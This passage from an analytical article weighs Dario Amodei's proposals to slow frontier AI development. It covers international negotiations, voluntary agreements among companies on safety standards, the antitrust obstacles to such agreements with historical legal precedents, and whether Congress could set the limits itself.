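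These proposals give developing countries more than Amodei's does and would give China more influence over the rules. They include no requirement to cap training or slow frontier research. Chinese and American negotiators could find common ground on testing and human control, but Beijing would want access to technology in return, which Amodei's chip controls are meant to deny.

### Agreements among companies

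Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He says that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for Congress, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He admits that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver.

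American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint standard for testing models would probably survive a legal challenge, but a promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to improve their models more slowly looks much more like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by agreeing not to conspire in this way. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was needed to prevent unsafe buildings.

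The law has a sensible purpose here, because companies that agreed to slow down could save money on research, keep prices high and use their safety rules to shut out newcomers. The New Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump to drop a proposed industry self-regulator by arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. The article adds that requiring companies to obtain certificates before they can reach the next level of ability may freeze the present ranking. But it cites the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a reason to doubt that the company has captured the government.

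Sacks replies that companies need no permission to slow down. Each can do so alone, but it would lose customers to the others, which is why Amodei wants them to act together. A waiver could let them agree on a narrow set of limits for a fixed period, supervised by a regulator who could end the agreement if the limits only protected profits. Foreign competitors would not be part of the agreement, so the waiver would also need a rule for what happens when the lead shrinks.

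Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, since companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. OpenAI says that democratic processes, not any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi. Without a waiver, a joint decision to slow down is the kind of self-regulation most likely to lead to antitrust lawsuits against those companies.
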